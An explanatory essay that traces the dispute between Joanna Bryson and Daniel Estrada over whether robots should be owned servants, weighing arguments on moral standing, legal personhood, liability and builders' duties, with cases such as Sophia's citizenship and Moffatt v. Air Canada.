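# Daniel Estrada against Joanna Bryson on whether robots should be owned servants

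## The question, the people and the course of the dispute

In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson published a book chapter called "Robots should be slaves". She argued that people should build, sell and regulate robots as servants they own, never as persons. The philosopher Daniel Estrada gave his fullest answer in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (2020). "Human supremacy" is Estrada's term for systematically privileging human interests over all others in public policy. He treats Bryson's work as a paradigm case, and he thinks human supremacy endangers people as well as machines.

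Estrada and Bryson disagree about whether a robot can have standing. Something has standing if its treatment matters, morally or legally, in its own right and not only because of its owner. A bicycle has no standing, so someone who smashes one wrongs its owner. A dog has some standing. Its owner may not torture it, because of what that would do to the dog.

If a passer-by kicks a robot that is delivering a meal, nobody disputes that the company that owns it can claim for the damage and the customer can complain about the spilt food. People do dispute whether the passer-by has also wronged the robot, that is, whether the robot is a moral patient, something to which others can owe duties. The question is clearer if the owner is alone in a warehouse and kicks the robot. No food is spilt and nobody else's property is damaged, so if the kick is still wrong, the reason has to lie with the robot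 or with the character of the kicker.

If the robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her ankle, the question is whom to blame. A moral agent is something that others can hold responsible for what it does. If the robot is not one, the blame has to fall on whoever designed, owned or operated it. Something can be a patient without being an agent, like a newborn baby, whom nobody blames for anything. Gunkel and Bryson (2014), in *Introduction to the special issue on machine morality*, used "moral subject" for anything that is an agent, a patient or both.

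Legislatures and courts decide what counts as a legal person. A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. If the delivery robot were a legal person, the pedestrian could sue the robot itself, and it would need its own money or insurance to pay her. Companies are legal persons, so the status cannot require feelings. The law can also protect something without making it a person, as it does with dogs.

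In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, a paper for a 2018 conference, Estrada (2017) made use of that gap. Crowds bully robots that work in public places, and he argued that the robots need protection whether or not they qualify as persons. He also raised a case that involved no physical abuse. San Francisco had restricted delivery robots on its sidewalks in 2017, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians, and Estrada asked how far a ban might infringe a right of the robots to use public space. Anyone who regards the robots as property will see only the company's interest at stake.

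### The dispute in dates

Bryson's side of the dispute began with a robot at MIT in the 1990s that did not work. She told Molinsky, who hosts the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that it had a head and torso, no arms, and cameras for eyes. Although its software was not running properly, passers-by told her it would be unethical to unplug it. She was mystified that they felt an obligation to what she called "a piece of scrap".

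In 1998 Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime presented a conference paper, "Just another artifact", in which they traced exaggerated fears of AI to over-identification, Bryson's term for treating a machine as more like a person than it is. They published a revised version, "Just an artifact", in 2011. In its abstract, they called both the fear of robot conquest and the hope that AI will perpetuate human culture indefinitely symptoms of a confusion about where ethics comes from.

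The original paper drew little notice. The organisers of a 2007 Oxford conference, "Artificial Companions in Society", then asked Bryson for the piece that became the 2010 chapter. She told Molinsky that she picked the title to finally get her message across. She now regrets it, because people cannot hear the word "slave" without thinking of human beings. Estrada notes that she apologised for the wording in 2015.

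Also in 2010, Bryson took part in a retreat that two British research councils held with industry leaders and policy experts. It produced five "Principles of Robotics", which class robots as products and humans as the responsible agents. Bryson dates the principles to 2011 in her lecture slides *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*. Molinsky calls them "her five principles", which overstates her part, since the 2017 journal version lists fourteen authors.

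The philosopher David Gunkel, who collaborated with Bryson, published his book *The Machine Question* in 2012. A symposium of the same name met in Birmingham that July. Gunkel, Bryson and Steve Torrance edited its proceedings, also titled *The Machine Question* (2012), and Bryson contributed the paper "Patiency is not a virtue". The 2014 special issue grew out of the same meeting. Gunkel later wrote *Robot Rights* (2018). He holds that standing arises from how we meet and respond to something, not from properties proved beforehand. According to Aarhus University's summary of his position, the current debate rests on an instrumental theory of technology that is out of touch with how people deal with robots.

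In May 2016, the question reached the European Parliament, where the Committee on Legal Affairs reasoned in its *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user. Under the law as the committee described it, the pedestrian with the broken ankle could not hold the robot itself liable. She had to trace the harm to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, or rely on strict liability (which requires no proof of fault) for a defective product or a dangerous object. The committee doubted that these rules would be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably.

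It therefore asked the European Commission to explore several remedies. The first was compulsory insurance, like that for cars. A compensation fund could back up the insurance, and the manufacturers, programmers, owners and users of a robot with such a fund might have limited liability for damage to property. The last was a new legal status, under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they cause.

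The main worry behind the proposal for electronic persons was who would pay for damage. Nothing in it depends on whether a robot can suffer, and it was not meant as a declaration of robot rights. In the code of conduct for engineers at the end of the draft, the committee kept "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is nearly the wording of the second British principle. The committee tabled its final *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in January 2017, and Parltrack, a site that logs the Parliament's business, lists a decision by the full Parliament the same year. That September, Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published an article against legal personhood for artificial entities.

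Estrada had meanwhile made his own proposal in the first episode of an online video series called *Made of Robots*. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) summarised it that June in *The social role defense of robot rights* as the view that some robots already take part in social life and deserve protection for that reason, whether or not they feel anything. Estrada defended the proposal in the comments. His conference paper on service robots followed in 2018.

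Between the video and the paper, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot with a woman's face built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. According to Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018), the award came during an event called the Future Investment Initiative, after Sophia had given a public interview. A reporter for The World's *Saudi Arabia has a new citizen* (2017) could not establish what rights came with the citizenship, and the company had not answered an inquiry. The same report described a Saudi woman whose four-year-old had no citizenship because the father was Lebanese. A Washington Post analysis carried by the South China Morning Post, *Saudi Arabia grants citizenship to Hong Kong robot Sophia*, also focused on how the robot's status compared with that of women and foreign workers.

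Bryson told The Verge that Saudi Arabia's award of citizenship to a robot was "obviously bullshit", a remark that Quartz repeated in *Saudi Arabia's robot citizen is eroding human rights*. She said it was about "having a supposed equal you can turn on and off". She had already made this complaint in her lecture slides, which described people who want AI that they can love and owe things to, "equals" over which they would have complete dominion. The award also shows how far legal labels can differ from moral ones, since nobody had shown that the robot was a moral agent or a moral patient.

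Her remark led to a public debate at CogX, a technology festival in London, in 2018. According to Estrada, the organisers first advertised it as a debate between Bryson and Sophia. Bryson objected on social media, and David Hanson, Sophia's creator, agreed to take the robot's place on stage. Estrada says that Bryson and Hanson talked largely about the virtues and risks of making robots humanlike. He wrote about the event that June in an online essay, "Sophia and her critics". His account may not be impartial, since he is Bryson's opponent in this dispute.

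Estrada presented his argument about human supremacy at two conferences in Virginia in 2019, one on gender, bodies and technology and the other on computer ethics. The proceedings of the second include a version titled *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (Estrada, 2019). In its abstract, he promised to discuss "a set of risks" related to classifying agents by type. In the journal article of the same title, published in May 2020, he added a discussion of animal advocacy and reduced the set to one specific risk, the classification itself.

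### Who answered whom

Very little of the dispute was a direct exchange between Bryson and Estrada. In the 2018 paper he cites her only in passing, as one of the people who have discussed robot rights in terms of personhood, and does not argue with her. The acknowledgements credit conversations with a long list of people, including Bryson, Gunkel and members of the "Robot Rights communities across social media", so he and Bryson probably had some informal contact. By 2020 she had become his main subject. He spends about ten of that year's article's twenty-seven pages of text on her work, from the 1998 paper to her 2018 articles and her public role since. He thanks Gunkel again in the acknowledgements, but not Bryson.

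Bryson seems never to have replied to the 2020 article, either in a journal or on her blog, and no later comment by either of them about the other has come to light. The closest thing to a reply is a letter she posted in May 2026, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026), which does not mention Estrada. She was writing to a correspondent who had read "Robots should be slaves" and her paper with Kime, and who had a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She calls the two papers her early work and says that she and her colleagues have developed the position much better since. She still concludes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood "would break justice and democracy".

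Little can be inferred from the silence, because academics leave most criticism unanswered and Estrada's article was easy to miss in the first issue of a new journal. The people involved were hardly strangers. The acknowledgements of *Rights for Robots*, a book that approaches the subject through animal and environmental law, name Bryson, Estrada and Gunkel among the experts who welcomed its author into the discussion. Bryson and Gunkel had edited a volume and written an introduction together while disagreeing about the main question, which is much closer to a real exchange than anything between Bryson and Estrada in print.

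Bryson has not replied to Estrada or said where she thinks he misreads her, so anyone who wants to check his criticism has to go back to what she wrote. Her remark about early work does not settle the matter, because Estrada also quotes the 2017 article on legal personhood, one of the three more recent papers she recommends in the letter. He quotes it as evidence that she had dropped the word "slave" but kept the view.

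## Bryson's case for robots as owned servants

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that robots should be "servants you own". She did not want them to be slaves in the normal sense, which she noted means people whom someone owns. She defined a robot as any artificial thing in the real world that turns perception into action. This includes programs that listen and talk, so her argument covers chatbots as well as machines with wheels.

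She makes four main claims:

1. Servants are good and useful, as long as having them dehumanises nobody.
2. A robot does not have to be a person to be a servant.
3. People are right to own robots, and it is natural that they do.
4. Nobody should let people believe that their robots are persons, because that would be wrong.

She adds that it would also be wrong to build a robot to which people owed what they owe a person. The full ownership position is that robots are property, that people owe them nothing as robots, and that builders must keep it that way. The title leaves out the claim about builders, on which much of the argument depends.

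### Why a robot should not count as a person

Human servants were once common. Bryson cites a survey of British villages between 1574 and 1821 in which about 30% of households had them. Cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could keep two people busy for twelve hours a day. Bryson argues that human servants have goals of their own, which they deserve to pursue, and that people who live together as unequals are open to frustration and exploitation. A robot could do the same work without these problems if it had no interests that the work could interfere with.

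Bryson thinks a robot need not suffer, because people decide what goes into it. They set its goals directly, or indirectly by specifying its intelligence or how it will acquire that intelligence. A robot that cannot reach its goal will feel distress only if someone has programmed it to find failure distressing. Otherwise, failure is just "a planning puzzle". A delivery robot could notice that a passer-by was kicking it, move away and alert its owner without suffering.

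The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people should treat anything that seems to act intentionally as an agent, because trivialising a sentient being would be so bad. Bryson replies that this policy has drawbacks too. She and Kime had traced over-identification to uncertainty about what makes someone human. People treat language as the mark of a human-like mind. They also use "conscious" both for mental states that someone can report and for whatever deserves moral concern, so they can easily conclude that a talking machine deserves concern.

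One of the drawbacks is lost time. People have limited time and attention for social relationships, and Bryson thinks they already spend too much of both on substitutes. The political scientist Robert Putnam had documented a massive decline in social ties during the twentieth century, and she suggests a likely explanation is that radio, television and computer games had used up the drive to socialise. She also concedes that isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog, so a robot companion might do some people more good than harm. She therefore doesn't want to stop anyone naming or petting a robot, and asks only that the majority understand it is a machine. She compares this to people who talk to their doorknobs but have relatives who know that doorknobs don't understand.

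On Philosophy Talk's radio episode *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022), Bryson used the scarcity of attention as a reason not to create new beings with moral claims on us. If moral concern is a finite resource, she asked, why would anyone design a system that needs it when they could design one that does not? Scarcity is a better reason for this than for denying a robot moral standing, which it cannot justify, since dogs take up a lot of attention and still matter.

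Bryson gives the least support for her claim that treating machines as human diminishes real humanity. She praises the wariness that people learned from the history of slavery, when owners labelled obviously human beings as inhuman. But she thinks that calling anything that senses, remembers and speaks "human" devalues the title for everyone. She comes closest to explaining how this harm would happen when she remarks that a robot's owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory, or switch it off at bedtime without asking, and may come to prefer such easy company to the risks of human company. This is plausible, but she gives no evidence that people who humanise robots treat other people worse.

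### Who takes the blame

Bryson's argument about institutions is stronger. When she wrote the chapter, robotics professors with government funding were suggesting that robots might make more ethical decisions than humans in some battlefield situations. She did not object to software that helps soldiers decide, only to the idea that the software itself decides. If a tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was defective. She argued that blaming the robot is like blaming American privates, as "bad apples", for abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, when the ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. Nobody expects moral agency from a dishwasher, and she saw no technological reason to expect it from a mobile gun. If armies could avoid responsibility by blaming robots, she expected police forces and post offices to do the same.

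Bryson's civilian example is Long Eaton, an unstaffed railway station in England. A train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or to find the passenger a taxi to the airport. The operator has saved on wages, but it has also reduced what it owes its customers to what a machine can do, and whoever pays for the machine decides what it can do. The example illustrates shrinking responsibility well, but nobody had mistaken the ticket machine for a person, so denying personhood to machines would not have helped the passenger. Bryson needs the further claim that granting machines personhood would make it easier for operators to avoid responsibility in this way.

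The "Principles of Robotics" deal with part of the problem by keeping a human being answerable for every machine. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, addressed their rules to the people who design, sell and use robots. They thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws made the mistake of addressing the robot. Their five rules are roughly these:

1. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
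2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and should be safe and secure.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group suggested a register for the fifth rule, like the British one for cars, so that the pedestrian with the broken ankle could find out who is responsible for the robot. The fourth rule was the hardest to phrase. The group wanted to allow robot toys that comfort people who cannot keep pets, but to stop manufacturers from telling attached owners that the toys have needs that cost money. They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, so the delivery robot may not give its attacker an electric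 shock.

In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (the EPSRC is one of the two research councils), Bryson (2016) recalled that the academics were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them, which companies and governments could exploit. In the journal version of the essay, Bryson (2017) explained that the principles serve partly as specifications for robots that can enter British society as legal products, and that the group did not design them for every conceivable robot. None of the five rules forbids building a robot that can suffer, so the 2010 chapter is stricter on this point.

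The 2017 article on legal personhood gives the argument missing from the station example. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson (2018) gave most of the credit for it to her two co-authors, both law professors. The three of them treat legal personality as a useful fiction. In their view, a legal system can confer it on almost anything, with as many or as few rights and duties as needed, and the decision should take into account how the change would affect the people the system already serves.

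Suppose the delivery company could register each robot as a legal person with a small bank account. The pedestrian sues the robot, wins, and finds the account empty. Courts can sometimes hold the humans who profit from an artificial person liable, but they rarely do. The article cites the International Tin Council as a warning. A group of states set up the Council and used it to try to corner the world tin market. It ran up debts, and when the price of tin collapsed, its creditors could not recover their money from the Council or the states. A robot with no humans directing it would be worse, because a court cannot usefully jail it or make it apologise. Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament's committee also proposed, would pay for the pedestrian's injury, but the company can buy insurance without making the robot a person, so personhood would add little for the victim.

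Bryson and her co-authors hedged this conclusion by allowing that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account. They also said that the law should favour human beings when equally weighty moral rights conflict. They called this speciesism, which is relevant to Estrada's charge of human supremacy. The liability argument is strong, but it does not apply to the robot in the warehouse, which the law could protect as it protects dogs.

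### The duty on builders

Bryson thinks owners owe a robot only the common decency they owe any artefact. People disapprove of someone who takes a sledgehammer to a rare car, but they do not think the car has been wronged. Builders, however, have a strict duty to make robots to which owners owe nothing more. They must make robots that cannot suffer, back up each robot's memory continuously at another site, and mass-produce bodies that are easy to swap. They should avoid a human shape if they can. They should also give owners access to the program as well as the friendly interface, so that owners see the machine as less human.

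Bryson's test is that nobody should hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building. An old man might be trapped on the same floor as the robot that has helped him for ten years. If the robot's memories exist only in its head, the fire will destroy them, and a rescuer who knows this may hesitate. If the memories are on a server elsewhere, the man loses only the robot's body. He can buy another and carry on much as before, perhaps after retraining the robot for a new home.

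If the robot could feel the flames, however, the rescuer would have a reason to hesitate even though a backup copy would start up safely the next day, so the builder must leave out suffering as well. A rescuer might also hesitate over a unique painting, which cannot be hurt, because nobody can replace it. The fire example also proves less about standing than Bryson might like. Most rescuers would save the man before his dog even though the dog has standing, so people can put humans first without denying that anything else counts.

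Bryson's case for owning robots therefore depends on their not being moral subjects. In a March 2016 update to a 2015 blog post, she agreed that nobody should own a moral subject, but argued that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. She would describe the artificial workers in *Blade Runner* and in the Czech play *Rossum's Universal Robots* as modified clones, and she wrote that "Clones should NOT be slaves". If someone proved that a certain robot was a moral patient, her position would imply that its builder had done wrong and that nobody should own it, so the proof would not refute her.

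In the same post she explained why she had stopped using the slave line in talks. She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so she expected audiences to take the line to mean that robots are not human, but the word's history interfered with that reading. She dropped the word but kept the argument, and the 2016 update still refers readers to the chapter. In 2021 she added that the metaphor had been fairly pervasive in electrical engineering, where people were now reconsidering it.

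The weakest premise in her 2016 reasoning is that people will own whatever they manufacture. She calls this a political and economic reality, but laws can change that reality. Josh Landy, a host of Philosophy Talk, asked her why people could not build such a robot, decline to own it and treat it properly. She answered that AI has to be a safe product, which its makers test and understand, and that an artificial friend may be a way of inserting "corporate extensions into our households". That is a good reason to be suspicious of companies that sell artificial friends, but it does not show that the law could not free a manufactured moral patient. Her 2017 article mentions that the Whanganui, a river in New Zealand, has a legal right not to be owned. Her argument about finite concern is a better answer, because even a free robot would make demands that nobody had needed to create.

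The abstract of *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) ends with the same duty, that people are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". Bryson argues that because people make both their machines and their ethical systems, whether an AI becomes a moral agent or a moral patient is a choice rather than something scientists can discover. Since redesigning a machine is easier than overhauling ethics, she recommends designing AI to disturb human society as little as possible. This argument works well for responsibility, which societies do assign, but less well for pain. If the robot in the warehouse did suffer when its owner kicked it, a collective decision to call it property would not reduce its pain.

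### Can builders know what they have built?

A builder can obey this duty reliably only if she can tell which designs produce a moral patient. Bryson has always doubted that the problem will arise. In 2010 she thought it technically unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer. She goes further in *Artificial consciousness, emotions, dreaming and ethics*, an undated web page that also discusses language models, where she says that artificial suffering "isn't really a coherent notion". She argues that suffering is a way biology forces an animal to attend to a problem, and that it cannot simply be removed, whereas a designer can add or remove a simulated emotion. She does not mind people saying that robots have consciousness, just as they say that robots have feet. Robot consciousness is no more like the human kind than robot feet are, and it does not change a robot's moral status.

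Bryson's argument from removal is not convincing, because an engineer's ability to delete a state does not show that no robot is in that state now. She admits that anaesthetics can temporarily reduce suffering in animals. If surgeons learned to switch off a patient's pain permanently, the patient would still have suffered before they did it.

Someone can also be responsible for a machine without knowing what it is like. Bryson's chain of decisions establishes that a company is answerable for what comes out of a learning process it starts, but the company may not have chosen the result in any detail, or understand it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that a full mechanical understanding of AI systems has long been infeasible. They reply that people can still check whether a system does its job. If it is supposed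 to mark the disputed points in two documents, an official can read the documents to check its work. That may be enough for accountability, but the official cannot learn from such a check whether the system suffers.

Others share Bryson's doubts about machine suffering. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right and suffering requires consciousness, ordinary digital robots probably meet Bryson's condition whatever their builders do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. One of their recommendations, headed "Non-conscious AI", is close to Bryson's duty. However, *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026),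 a paper on Google DeepMind's website, warns that disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious could be deep and difficult to resolve.

If that disagreement lasts, builders can lower the risk but cannot certify that they have met the condition. Someone would then have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. A strict rule against building anything that might be a moral patient could rule out many useful machines, while a lax one would let companies own things that perhaps nobody should own. Bryson's arguments do not settle how much doubt to accept, because she thinks the doubt is misplaced.

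### Her position since chatbots

People who believe that their chatbot is sentient now write to Bryson almost every week. Bryson (2025) published an open letter to them in *Sense of sentience*. She tells them that "their" AI is not their own, because it is a small interface to a model that millions of others share, customised with a little stored data about each user. She compares it to a magic mirror that mixes the user's reflection with an average of some society's culture and the company's chosen guardrails. She fears that such users are giving up their agency to a corporation.

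Chatbots fit the 2010 duties only in part. The model has no body that a fire could destroy, and a company can copy it. But Bryson says companies pay people to help train in a "facade of human-likeness", and Schmitz and Bryson note that providers now commonly hide a model's workings from its users. The phrase "servants you own" fits even less well, because the company owns the chatbot and the customer only gets to use it for some of the time. In 2010 Bryson imagined a household robot that took its goals from its owner and could count as an extension of the owner's mind, but in 2022 she told Philosophy Talk that a phone expresses its user, the company that sold it and the government that regulates it.

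She has also stopped describing AI simply as a tool, as the commentary on the "Principles of Robotics" did throughout. Schmitz and Bryson think the newest systems are too general, too autonomous and too deeply built into organisations for that description. They call AI in government offices the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, infrastructure that adds to what officials can do while humans keep all the responsibility. If an office treats the system as responsible, it creates what they call an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that nobody notices because the blame seems to have been assigned.

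Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI can be a moral agent because others cannot reliably deter it from doing wrong. This reason does not depend on consciousness or pain, for which they say no agreed measures exist. Humans fear prison and loss of status, and they cannot switch the fear off. Bryson told Philosophy Talk that a programmer could make a robot count how long it has been alone, but that the count would not affect the robot as isolation affects a person. An operator or a hacker could also delete the count. Schmitz and Bryson accept that people often treat a system as a moral patient based on how it comes across. They object that a company could then win this status for its product with a big enough advertising budget, an objection that matters for both Estrada and Gunkel.

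Bryson put the conclusion most bluntly in her letter of May 2026. She wrote that if people gave responsibility to anything that a factory can make and quickly copy, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". The largest models are harder to copy, but she classes them as corporate infrastructure, and corporations are not people either. Her view has hardened since 2017, when she and her co-authors thought careful planning might make robots accountable. In 2022 she only suspected that a society's moral agents have to be more or less peers, and now she says nobody can build a peer. Even if she is right, robots could still be moral patients. A dog has moral standing without being its owner's peer, so people who cannot build a peer might still build something that can be wronged.

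## Estrada's charge of human supremacy

Estrada borrowed the term "human supremacy" from animal advocates and environmental ethicists, who use it to criticize policies that neglect the welfare of animals and ecosystems. The term describes what institutions do more than what individuals feel. Under this definition, a government that systematically puts human interests first is human supremacist, but a woman who cares more about her children than about a delivery robot is not.

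Bryson and her two co-authors came close to accepting the label in 2017, when they called their own position speciesism. Estrada rejects that word because machines are not a species, and uses "human supremacy" instead. However, the rule he quotes from them only breaks ties between equally weighty moral rights, which is much weaker than systematic privilege. Bryson's ownership position fits his definition better, because under it a robot has no interests to weigh.

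Estrada calls the analogy between human supremacy and white supremacy "deliberately provocative", but he limits it to a shared tactic of sorting agents into types and privileging one type. He does not compare anything robots might experience with what oppressed people go through, and he does not claim to speak for robots or to "liberate" them. He accepts that comparing oppressed people to livestock is insensitive, because slavery relied on the same comparison, and that oppressed people fight for their own freedom, whereas animals need humans to campaign for them.

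Estrada does not always stay within these limits. In 2019 Google chose Bryson for an advisory council whose members included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google closed the council after immigrant and LGBTQ tech workers protested, and Bryson defended both the council and James's place on it. Estrada grants that Bryson does not share James's politics and says he does not want to smear her, but he then writes that she has adapted to robotics "the same white supremacist reasoning" that motivates the foundation. He shows only that Bryson and the foundation are both interested in classifying agents, which almost every legal system does.

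### Is it a mistake to identify with a machine?

Bryson and Kime began *Just Another Artifact* with a 1995 workshop whose participants imagined machines making all critical decisions and inevitably deciding that humanity was not worth supporting. Bryson and Kime thought that ethics evolved to hold human societies together and that it works through empathy, with people feeling obliged to whatever they identify with, most of all themselves and their families. Estrada objects that if identification produces obligations, people who identify with machines would seem to acquire obligations to them, and Bryson and Kime need a reason to call that a mistake.

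One reason they gave is that people overestimate what machines can do. Estrada replies that fans of a struggling sports team may overestimate its chances, but nobody concludes they are wrong to support it.

This is a good reply to the claim that identifying with a machine is a conceptual error. It is weaker against the 2010 chapter, where Bryson judged over-identification by how much time and money a person gives to a machine, what that person sacrifices to do so, and whether the benefits outweigh the loss to everyone affected. She even allowed that the net effect could be beneficial. By that measure, a fan can love her team as much as she likes, but she makes a mistake if she bets her rent money on it. Similarly, an owner who thinks her robot understands danger may leave it in charge of a toddler.

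Estrada also suggests that Bryson and Kime's own theory leaves the matter open. If ethics exists to keep societies together, someone has to find out whether empathy with machines helps or hurts, and designers might be able to use it.

### Does concern run out?

Bryson and Kime's other reason was that machines, like fine art, compete with people for resources. They pointed out that the resources used to maintain the *Mona Lisa* could go to people in need. Estrada thinks they assume that concern is zero-sum, and answers that public art may well make a society more empathetic.

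Estrada's example from computing is #botALLY, a community of programmers who made automated accounts, or bots, for Twitter. When a new automation policy threatened many harmless bots, the programmers organised under that hashtag and persuaded the company to let some of the bots continue. One of them, Darius Kazemi, ran a bot that made jokes by swapping the subjects of two headlines. When the subjects were of different genders, the result could read as a transphobic insult, so Kazemi wrote a filter to catch these cases. Estrada concludes that identifying closely with bots can lead developers to take more responsibility for them, without harming people.

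Bryson could accept almost all of this. *Ethical bot-making*, by the bot-maker mewo2, sets out guidelines drawn from the community, including the rule that "a bot is an extension of its creator's will". The accompanying explanation describes a bot as "nothing but a set of instructions we give to a computer" and blames the maker, not the persona, for what it does. In 2010 Bryson likewise wrote that people could see a robot as an extension of its owner. Kazemi told Estrada that the name was partly a joke, and that it stood for well-meaning makers of art bots more than for "friends of robots qua robots". The programmers seem to identify with their bots roughly as a novelist does with a novel. The comparison is Bryson's own. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she tells readers to start with another piece, on why robots are more like novels than children.

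Her point about attention is harder to answer, because time spent with a chatbot cannot also be spent with a friend. Experiments can test whether people give up friends for chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, the most popular companion chatbot in the United States, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

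These results count against the idea that chatbots quickly replace human contact. They are less relevant to Bryson's worry, which was about habits that build up over decades and also covered computer games. If both groups had lost a little time with their friends, comparing them would not have shown it.

### Who is the slave metaphor for?

Estrada objects that Bryson's metaphor works only on readers who picture themselves as the owners. He quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin on a 1965 magazine article which promised that "we'll all have personal slaves again", meaning robots. Benjamin remarked that this "we" did not include the descendants of the people Lincoln freed. Estrada makes the same complaint about Bryson's passage on servants in British villages, asking in a footnote what the 70% of households without servants did if servants were essential.

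Bryson does answer that in her text, where she wrote that outside help was essential if wives and other kin could not work in the house full time. She was also less nostalgic about service than Estrada suggests, noting that Virginia Woolf paid her live-in servants only 1% of her own income.

The objection still has force, because Bryson had a harmless metaphor available and put the offensive one in the title. In one sentence, she suggested that readers who might object to a slave in the home for "personal, historical or cultural reasons" could instead think of the robot as part of their extended mind. Estrada thinks this clashes with Bryson's warnings about identifying with machines, since people identify strongly with tools that extend them. But the two need not clash, because someone can think of a robot as part of herself without thinking of it as another person who has claims on her.

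Estrada writes that Bryson later apologised for the word "slave", though not for the ideology behind it. The post he cites contains no apology, only an explanation of why she stopped using the line in talks, which amounts to admitting that she misjudged her audience. She came closer to disowning the metaphor in 2021, when she added that it "may now seem insane" that she ever came up with it.

Estrada is also careless with Bryson's four main claims. He lists them accurately, but on the next page he condemns her for an appeal to slavery and servitude as "good and useful, … right and natural". Bryson said that having servants is good and useful "provided no one is dehumanised", and that owning robots is right and natural. Estrada's ellipsis drops her condition and merges separate claims about servants and robots into one about slavery. Later he puts "servants are useful and good" in quotation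 marks, although her chapter does not contain that sentence.

Estrada and Bryson do disagree, despite the misquotation. According to Estrada, Bryson thinks the problem with slavery was that "we were enslaving the wrong things". She would have to accept something like this, because her main objection to human servants is that they have goals they deserve to pursue. If a machine has no such goals, she sees nobody to dominate. Estrada thinks an ideology of domination is dangerous whatever is being dominated. He gives no evidence that owning robots leads people to dominate one another, just as Bryson gave none that humanising robots makes people treat each other worse.

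### Have companies used robots to escape liability?

Bryson warned that a company could shift responsibility for its decisions onto its machines. Estrada answers that she cites no case of anyone using a human-like robot to evade liability, and that liability law does not depend on whether people feel empathy.

A case has come up since he wrote. Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, the airline's website chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later told Moffatt that this was not allowed, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference. According to the tribunal's decision, quoted in Sookman (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives,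 including a chatbot. The tribunal said that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Bryson was therefore right that a company would try this. The tribunal also reasoned much as she would, by treating the chatbot as part of the company's product. The case supports her objection to legal personhood for machines, but it neither supports nor weakens her objection to human-like design, because Air Canada's argument had nothing to do with how human the chatbot seemed.

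Estrada understates how much Bryson and her colleagues cared about accountability. He says the "Principles of Robotics" create the impression that the main risk is confusion about what robots are, but he quotes only the opening words of four of the five rules, such as "Robots are products". The parts he cuts deal with weapons, privacy law, safety and the deception of vulnerable users. He also leaves out the rule about tracing who is legally responsible.

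### Ideal theory

The philosopher Charles Mills used "ideal theory" to mean theorising that starts from an idealised society and leaves out actual oppression. Mills thought it served the privileged, whose lives come closest to the ideal. Estrada combines this with Rosi Braidotti's criticism of attempts to rescue "the human" as a moral standard after people have begun to doubt it. Estrada calls such attempts "reactionary posthumanism". Braidotti's example was Martha Nussbaum's defence of liberal education, which Braidotti thought ignored how universities had come to operate like corporations. Estrada does not judge whether that is fair to Nussbaum, but he sees the same pattern in Bryson. He argues that she presents herself as speaking for humanity while her ideals of stability and clear rank protect whoever already has power.

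Later that year, Estrada's *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) extended the diagnosis to the whole field and named the robot-rights debates as one case. He thought the mixture of disciplines was partly to blame, because scholars with different training can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and work together on that basis without deciding what it requires in a real case. He also blamed the field's dependence on the technology industry, asking, "Why bite the hand that feeds us?"

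Some of Bryson's chapter fits the description. She hoped that more and more people would own robots, so that everyone could spend less time on chores, but she did not ask who could afford a robot or whose wages it would replace. She also wrote that liberal democracies tend to regard every citizen's life and mind as a valuable resource. Mills would have replied that societies have never recognised most human beings as persons.

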